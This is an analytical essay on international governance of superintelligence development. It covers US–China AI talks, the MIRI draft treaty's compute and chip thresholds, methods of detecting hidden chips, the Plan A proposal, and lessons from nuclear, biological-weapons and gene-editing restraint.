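| Cooperation | The military agreement would hold despite competition | Xi wanted closer coordination on security risks, and Trump wanted cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" |
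| Competition | American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models | Not mentioned |
| Limits on developing AI | None | None |

Xinhua reported Xi's general statement about human control as his own view and did not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase that neither Bessent nor Xinhua used. It also reports that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining the term. A treaty limiting superintelligence would have to define it first.

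If both sides accept it, the military agreement would extend a promise that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It could reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would govern only how armed forces use AI. It would not limit how capable AI may become, so a state could fully comply while building superintelligence.

The incident channel may do more, though indirectly. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. If both governments used the channel honestly, each would learn about the other's accidents. This, like sharing test results, might bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which the assurance game requires. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December,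 at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What a state project would need

A government could also build superintelligence itself. The compute for the year of research surrounding a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would cost $6 billion to $14 billion, at most about 1.5% of an American defence budget of around $1 trillion. China's official defence budget is roughly a quarter as large, so the same project would take up to about 6% of it. Both governments could afford this, although money is not the main difficulty.

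If the project split its compute between research and final training in the same ratio as OpenAI, it would need about 830,000 H100e and almost a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The US government doesn't appear to own nearly that many chips. Solstice, which the Department of Energy announced in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100e. A government that didn't want to wait two years for a new site would have to rent or take over a company's data centres.

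A secret government project would need perhaps 300 skilled people. Most people with the right skills work for a handful of companies, and their colleagues would notice if dozens left for jobs they couldn't discuss. A new site would also be hard to hide.

A secret project inside an existing company would avoid most of these problems. The chips and staff would already be in place, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a known data centre is serving customers or training a new model. The government would provide money and legal protection, and order the company to keep quiet. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already lets the president require companies to give government orders priority. In China, the state could combine several companies' chips.

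A government could shield a company more openly by exempting it. The EU AI Act already excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a treaty or national law might contain a similar exception. If the exception covered development as well as use, a company could continue an otherwise forbidden project under a defence contract. Its competitors would then have good reason to seek such contracts too.

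A bilateral agreement would also leave out other states. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those countries could now afford a frontier project, but the United Arab Emirates may soon have enough chips on its territory. If the United States and China both held back, a smaller state would have a better chance of building superintelligence first. But the two would have strong reasons to stop it, and much more power over it than over each other.

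## How control of computing power would work

A rule against superintelligence needs something that inspectors can check, and chips are easier to check than methods or model weights. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and each can be in only one project's data centre at a time. They also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of firms. Methods, by contrast, spread when researchers talk or change jobs, and anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them.

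Most of the computing power useful for AI progress is in a few places. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of it is in large data centres owned by big companies. Governments could therefore ignore laptops and the small servers of most start-ups.

The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous the model is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) favors limiting a model's capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. A developer can estimate in advance how much computation training will take, and an inspector can check that estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run.

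### From registration to punishment

The November 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is one of the most detailed plans for a ban. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The United States and China would each have a veto on a two-member Executive Council, which would oversee the technical body that runs the inspections.

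If a company owned 500 H100s, its government would have to register the chips within 120 days of the treaty's start, listing their type, location and serial numbers where available. A cluster this small would have to move to a larger monitored site, though the company would still own the chips and could use them remotely. The government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

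Suppose the company then wants to train a model with 5×10²³ FLOP, which would take its chips about a month at 40% of their peak speed. It would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would allow only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. A run of 2×10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal unless the body made an exception, as it might for medicine or self-driving cars.

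The company could also use its chips to run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the company would have to switch them off.

A government that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to give access within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, and both countries would also rely on their own satellites and spies, but this veto is still a serious weakness in a treaty between two countries that distrust each other.

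Punishments start with tighter monitoring, loss of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. These threats might work against a small country, but between the United States and China they have the same problems as deterrence by sabotage, including the risk of nuclear war.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. They admit that a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be much harder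 to notice than a large project.

The draft lets existing models run because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence. That assumption is less plausible now, since a year later Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of its AI development work. A treaty signed now would probably have to control what people use models for as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more intrusive.

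### What 16 chips can do

The 16-chip limit is meant to make the training limits hard to break in private. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3×10¹⁵ operations a second. They need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, which shortens these times to about a week and two years. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would come near the 16-chip limit.

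Better training methods weaken all these limits. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, 16 chips could train a model in six months that used to take them five years. After a second tenfold gain, the same model would take 18 days. Even after the first gain, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that used to need 10²⁵, which is more than DeepSeek used to train R1. Governments would have to lower the ban's threshold to 10²³ FLOP and the cluster limit to one or two H100s to offset a single tenfold gain.

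How long a limit would hold depends on how far it is below the danger level. Suppose superintelligence takes 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods, which is an invented figure. For a developer whose runs stay at the legal limit, the catch-up formula gives these delays:

| Ban on runs above | Tenfold gains needed to get under it | Years if efficiency grows 1.5× a year | Years at 3× | Years at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
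| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 | 23 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 | 17 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1 |

The main argument for restricting research is that it would make a ban on large training runs last longer. If the restrictions slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would hold for 23 years instead of eight. The ban might slow the gains by itself, since some improvements only show up at large scale. But a single breakthrough could erase years of protection at once, and a completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that none of these limits would constrain it.

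### Where to draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Only four set thresholds. Besides the draft treaty, these are a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The last two also limit processing speed, which the table converts to a number of H100s by assuming that each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

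| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Chips that need a licence or monitoring | Chips banned outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100s | No limit given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
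| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, would have needed a licence under Miotti's and Aguirre's plans but would have broken the other two bans. R1, at about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, would have broken only the draft treaty's ban. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would forbid training runs of a size that many companies had already completed. If the two limits on computing speed apply to whole data centres, each of the seven largest sites of June 2026 would exceed both.

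A low limit lasts longer but is much harder to enforce, because smaller clusters can break it. The next table shows how long a hidden cluster of a given size would take to break a limit when running at 40% of peak speed, and when governments should have found clusters of that size under the draft treaty.

| Cluster (H100e) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP | Target date for finding it |
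|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 80 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 10 months | 800 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | Year 2 |

To enforce a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would have to find sites with tens of thousands of chips, while a ban at 10²⁴ would require finding sites with only a hundred. If superintelligence needs far more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the higher limit is better because it is easier to check and interferes with fewer people. Nobody knows whether it does, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high.

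### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could monitor known data centres and track new chips even under a low limit. Governments could shut down a known site as a last resort, and inspectors could watch every factory that makes advanced chips because there are so few. Governments are most likely to fail at finding undeclared chips that people already own.

Sales records are the best place to start tracing chips. Using public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Governments could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for. If each matched an H100 and one project had them all, it could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. That is a rough upper limit on what could be hidden, and there is no evidence that anyone has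 gathered that many unaccounted-for chips.

Satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100e or more, because a site that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. An automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample included only a few of those. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out from electricity records, because the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 H100e comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e might escape notice if its operator tried hard to hide it.

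Features built into chips could report where a chip is or limit what it does. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and weaker ones only months. Separate monitoring devices installed in data centres might be ready sooner, in one to two years according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. 80,000 Hours says the first set would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and equipping each new data centre would add 0.1 to 1% to its price. For a typical one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion, that is $38 million to $380 million.

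| Method | Readiness | Actors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and production records | Available now | Buyers outside legal channels, and states that make their own chips |
| Site inspections | Available now, if the host country allows access | Projects that nobody has declared or suspects |
| Satellite and power data | Available now | Projects with fewer than about 10,000 H100e |
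| Features on the chips | Two to five years for strong versions | Owners of older chips, and states able to defeat the protections |
| Monitoring devices in data centres | One to two years | Projects at undeclared sites |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could begin now, with legal protection and asylum | Small, loyal teams, especially where speaking out is dangerous |

Large companies in member countries would have little chance of evading all of these checks. Their chips are in the sales records, their sites are visible from space, and thousands of employees know what they are working on. A government has a much better chance because it controls the inspectors, the records and the penalties for talking. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home. Control of compute could therefore stop most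 companies from building superintelligence more easily than it could stop the two governments.

Hidden chips would become less of a problem if inspectors tracked all new ones, because AI chips typically last only a few years. But if training efficiency tripled every year, a hidden stock could gain in effective power faster than it wore out.

Kokotajlo argues that people who fear hidden projects should worry even more about visible ones. If a hidden project with 100,000 chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, which have far more chips, should be able to do it in months. If progress is slow and depends on compute, a hidden project is less dangerous and the rule is easier to enforce. This argument is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not show that a ban would hold for decades, since a small project might eventually succeed while everyone else kept to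 the rules.

### Plan A

The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an alternative, Plan A, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 and many more actors get close to building it first.

The United States and China would put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both countries could audit. They would forbid the rapid cycle in which AI improves AI, and would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI was about as good as the best human experts, then use that AI to work on safety. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

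Companies would have to publish almost everything about their frontier research, including how they design and train their models, but their customers' data would stay private. This is meant to let followers catch up, which would reduce the risk that a few companies or one government use a monopoly on superintelligence to take power. Another expected benefit is that competitors reading each other's research logs would notice dangerous work faster than an auditor who visits once a month.

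Other plans would keep the group of builders small. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports verification technology but also recommends that the United States extend its lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. Some writers have proposed a single international project. A small group is easier to watch and has fewer chances to cause an accident, but its members would have enormous power over everyone else.

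In Gan's race model, either a common limit or immediate sharing of every discovery removes the extra incentive to race, and Plan A includes both. The larger number of capable actors might therefore do little harm while the agreement held. If the agreement collapsed, there would be more competitors than before, each with better methods and more chips. Kokotajlo says a country one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

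Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new data centres. The chips might stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country, or each country might build its new sites in third countries where its rival could seize them. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a government might not carry out the threat, because retaliation would ruin its own economy. Kokotajlo wants the damage to be severe, so that governments carry out the threat only to prevent something worse. The threat might deter an open dash for superintelligence, but it would not stop an unsafe project that looked probably safe. He considers mistaken approval by regulators the plan's greatest danger.

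Another version would stop construction of new data centres but let methods keep improving. If the agreement failed, racing countries would need years to build more chips. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The choice affects how many actors could build superintelligence, because better methods help anyone who learns them, including actors with few chips, while extra data centres help only the actors that control them.

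A ban and Plan A also differ in how well they could tolerate hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be 300,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 100 days. Missing that many could be disastrous under a ban. Plan A can tolerate it for a while because the open projects would have over 60 times as much compute and could stay ahead. Plan A calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. However, a hidden project could also read everything the open ones published.

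Critics doubt that Plan A slows research enough. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that free communication between researchers would probably lead to an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that the plan is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy makes it harder for other developers to catch up, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know whether the leading developers are being careful.

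The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before seeking a deal. He suggests requiring frontier companies to use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers, which he guesses would slow progress by 25 to 50%. OpenAI used only about half its compute that way in 2025. He expects Chinese developers to slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones.

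### Objections

Both plans involve a lot of surveillance. Under the draft treaty, foreign inspectors could examine a company's training data, and governments would monitor researchers' jobs. Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty would affect very few people directly. That would be true at first, but the number could grow. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. If efficiency gains ever made ordinary computers dangerous, governments would have to either monitor private homes or give up on controlling computing power. Scher and colleagues call such monitoring undesirable and possibly infeasible, and they want to restrict a small group of researchers now partly to avoid monitoring everyone else later.

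A treaty run by two governments could also concentrate power. The United States and China could use their vetoes to exempt their own projects or to keep other countries' AI industries weak. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This answer is less convincing if superintelligence is decades away, because a government could then misuse the treaty's powers for years before any comparable danger existed to justify them.

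Delay would also lead to more deaths if more capable AI could cure diseases or prevent wars and pandemics. Kokotajlo replies that today's AI would transform the world over 20 years even if it never improved. Plan A also allows much stronger AI before the pause, with an economy that roughly doubles every year. The draft treaty would allow fewer of these benefits, because it would permit specialised medical models but not a general AI scientist. Its supporters therefore have to argue that the benefits would still come later.

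Countries that refuse to join could undermine any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to restrain other countries, the next one might take a couple of years to catch up. Their proposed treaty would deny chips and chipmaking machines to countries outside it and offer members supervised access to both. Most countries would have a strong incentive to join, since only China could now attempt a frontier project without American chips. Taiwan, whose factories make almost all AI chips, could not easily sign a treaty with China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections under a separate arrangement.

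Members can also leave with 12 months' notice, but the draft requires them to give up or destroy their large chip clusters during that period. A country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and the other members might be unable to force the United States or China to do so. Scher and colleagues mention one remedy, chips that stop working without approval from several countries, but these would have to be in place before any country decided to leave.

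## What earlier dangerous technologies show

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons decided not to, as Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risk, points out in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Some people think a ban on superintelligence would fail whatever its terms, because people eventually build whatever they can. Robichaud quotes and disagrees with a version of this idea from Sam Altman, who in 2019 paraphrased J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, as saying that "technology happens because it is possible".

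The Soviet Union greatly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it, but when one scientist broke the professional norm against creating gene-edited babies, almost nobody followed him. Three hand-picked cases can't show how often restraint works, but they can test whether people always build what they can. They also differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how far their lessons apply.

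| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Gene-edited babies | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | None | Advanced chips, though a given result takes fewer every year |
| Visibility | High: large plants and detectable tests | Low: the same equipment makes vaccines | Low until someone announces a birth | High for large data centres, low for what they compute |
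| Private profit | Small | Very small | Small so far | Very large |
| Does one success change everything? | No, except perhaps the first | No, unless it starts a pandemic | No | Possibly, if it is superintelligence |

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, US President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He also said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Kennedy was warning of what might happen without a ban on nuclear tests, though people often retell his remarks as a failed forecast. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban that August.

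There were six nuclear powers by 1970, counting Israel, and seven by 1975. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, lists nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The spread has slowed. According to *Proliferation, Nuclear*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, five countries held their first nuclear tests between 1945 and 1964, and only three more have done so since, the last in 2006. Taipei Times (2024) cites defenders of the nonproliferation system who think this slow pace is as important as the total.

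US officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would get the bomb and later overestimated how many other countries would. In 1949 a US intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American project, tested one within months of the report. In early 1963 the Pentagon expected eight more countries to have the bomb by 1973, but only China and Israel did. India and South Africa got it later, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never did.

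Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Ten acquired deliverable weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six. The two research centres that published the paper disagree on whether 16 or 17 countries launched a programme. Either way, more countries stopped before launching a programme (14 or 15) than launched one without getting a weapon (six or seven). About a third of the countries that explored the bomb acquired it, compared with about 60% of those that launched a programme.

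### What kept the number down

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and raising that share to the roughly 90% used in weapons takes a plant full of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant has to separate it from the used fuel. Inspectors therefore know which few kinds of plant to watch.

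About two dozen countries without nuclear weapons keep some ability to make them, so scarcity alone can't explain why they have none. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies that didn't build their own. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the five countries that had already tested weapons could keep them, and the other members promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants to check that nobody diverts material. After India's 1974 test, exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under IAEA safeguards.

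Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more. The nuclear experts Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda put more weight on coercion, at least in the most important cases (summarised in Rinaldi 2026, *Cosa possono insegnarci le armi nucleari sulla regolamentazione dell'IA*). South Korea and Taiwan gave up early programmes after the United States threatened to withdraw military support. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Libya surrendered its programme under American and British pressure.

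Both explanations may be right, but about different countries. The norm and the cost would explain why so many governments never launched a programme. Coercion would explain most of the six or seven programmes that were launched and failed, if Bleek's count includes all five of these cases. A rule against superintelligence would mainly have to deal with actors that have already started, because the leading developers are well under way.

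### How the exceptions got through

Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their weapons programs did not violate it. India made its first nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and later sold the technology abroad. North Korea signed the treaty, secretly extracted plutonium, and then withdrew.

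Inspections were weak because, under a basic agreement, the IAEA visits only the sites that a country declares. It missed a secret programme in Iraq, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then wrote stricter rules that give inspectors more access, and about 140 states have accepted them. But a country can still legally enrich uranium for power stations and stop just short of building a weapon. Robichaud thinks a country that cheated patiently would probably succeed.

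The nuclear non-proliferation system is now under strain. Heather Williams's *Disarmament by Replacement* (2026) reports that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) failed to reach consensus at their spring 2026 review conference, the third failure in a row. Force can delay a nuclear programme, but it can also give the target a stronger reason to want the weapon. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, its Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged the authorities in November to consider leaving the NPT, as 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) report in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. The Assembly argued that repeated threats showed Iran could no longer rely on international bodies. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a similar debate in parliament.

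The treaty also did little to limit countries that already had the bomb. At the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. The world total has fallen to about 12,200, but Williams finds that states have almost never given up weapons they still valued.

### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and was among the first to sign. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which secretly developed weapons while openly making vaccines and medicines. Over the next 15 years the Soviet programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

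Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme but couldn't prove it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. The first senior scientist to defect from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, 16 years after Biopreparat began. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

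The convention gave nobody the power to check whether members were complying. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that there is still no global agency responsible for inspections. Diplomats spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. AI developers could raise the same objection to foreign inspectors in their data centres.

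President Richard Nixon ended the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, but this failed to reassure the Soviets. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme Biopreparat who defected in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were lying and had carried on in secret. Such distrust can keep both sides racing in an assurance game, where each would prefer to stop if it could trust the other to stop too.

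A hidden AI project would be easier to find than a hidden germ-weapons plant in one respect, because inspectors could count its chips. But a data centre can use the same machines to train a forbidden model and serve customers, much as the fermenters at Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons programme, could make either vaccines or weapons. Biopreparat also weakens the argument that large secret projects soon leak. Tens of thousands of people kept it largely hidden for well over a decade, in a closed country that punished people for talking. Companies in Silicon Valley would find it much harder to keep such a secret, though an authoritarian government might not.

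The ban on germ weapons had some effect. Most countries that joined it don't appear to have these weapons, and governments rarely boast of having them. But germ weapons are hard to control and add little for a state with nuclear weapons, so many governments may have given up something they did not want. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

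Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the changes can pass to later generations. It needs no scarce material. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is cheap, and many fertility clinics have most of the other equipment. The main restraint on scientists was a professional norm, backed by law in many countries. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to try for a pregnancy using germline editing until researchers had settled questions of safety and society had broadly agreed to it.

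In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to copy a natural mutation that protects against HIV, but neither girl had exactly that mutation. Several American scientists had known about the work in advance and had not made it public, which shows that a norm that relies on colleagues to raise the alarm can fail even when they disapprove.

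Scientists in China and abroad condemned He, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. A third child had been born by then. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The ethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of 96 countries prohibited heritable editing and none expressly allowed it. Some prominent scientists called for a global moratorium, but no binding treaty followed.

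Other scientists did not rush to imitate him, either. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy, but he is not known to have done so, and nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. Human cloning has a similar record. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and had cloned monkeys by early 2018, but nobody has presented convincing evidence of a cloned person.

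The lack of imitators is good evidence that one breach need not destroy a norm. It is weaker evidence that a norm could hold back AI companies, because few people stood to gain from copying He Jiankui. Parents can avoid many inherited diseases by screening embryos, and a scientist who broke the rule risked prison for a result that might harm a child. Commercial interest may now be growing. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would not go ahead unless research showed the method was safe.

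A breach of a ban on superintelligence would be harder to recover from than He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment. His experiment affected three children and their families, and governments had years to respond. If one developer secretly built a superintelligence and lost control of it, there might be no chance to prosecute anyone or improve the law.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give three reasons against treating AI like nuclear technology. First, AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few. Second, no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium, since smugglers trade chips, China may learn to make its own, and better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Third, the benefits of AI grow gradually as it improves, whereas a country either has the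 bomb or doesn't. They would rather govern AI through bodies like those that regulate medicines and aviation.

The last of these reasons is the weakest argument against a ban on superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. AI's wide usefulness is also less of an obstacle if a rule covers only the largest training runs and leaves hospitals and banks free to use existing models. Such a rule would still be expensive, because companies expect to profit from the next model too.

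Their point about inputs is much stronger. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and it is still physically impossible to make one with a tiny amount. If the amount required had fallen threefold each year, as the compute needed for a given AI capability may be doing, a tenth of a gram would have been enough after ten years, and no inspection system could have controlled quantities that small. Controls on chips can work like nuclear controls only while dangerous training runs remain large.

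Klyman and Piliero accept that chips, like enriched uranium, are a physical input, but they find more differences than similarities. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb material, while the AI that helps design a drug might also help design a poison. Governments controlled the early nuclear programmes, whereas in 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Moving a reactor across a border is hard to hide, but anyone can copy a released model. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing such a capability to the public. She still finds the comparison useful as a warning against letting individuals make decisions that could harm millions.

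Robichaud defends a limited version of the comparison. He argues that rules that start weak can become strong, as nuclear safeguards did over about three decades, and that norms can persuade leaders to give up something within their reach. He also argues that regulators should look for the scarce input, which for AI is probably compute. He concedes that inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like, while experts don't agree on which AI activities are unsafe. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear inspections that the technical work should be prepared now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

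The slow growth of nuclear safeguards is less reassuring than Robichaud suggests. The horror of Hiroshima helped create the norm, and India's test and Iraq's secret programme led to stricter controls. Governments could learn from these failures because none was final. If superintelligence could cause a catastrophe soon after someone first built it, a rule might have to work before anyone had seen such a failure.

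The NPT also had an easier task than a ban would, because it limited how many more countries got the bomb after five had tested it. Rinaldi similarly argues that such a system for AI would settle who may build the most powerful models, but not whether anyone should. No rule or agreement stopped the first bomb. American scientists began work partly because they feared Germany would build one first, but the American project continued after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that the German one was far behind. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

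Nuclear history is more encouraging about countries that depend on a great power. American pressure got South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programmes because both relied on the United States for protection. Such pressure might work on the United Arab Emirates today because its data centres rely on American chips. The United States and China have no such protector, and outside pressure has never made either of them give up a nuclear weapon they wanted.
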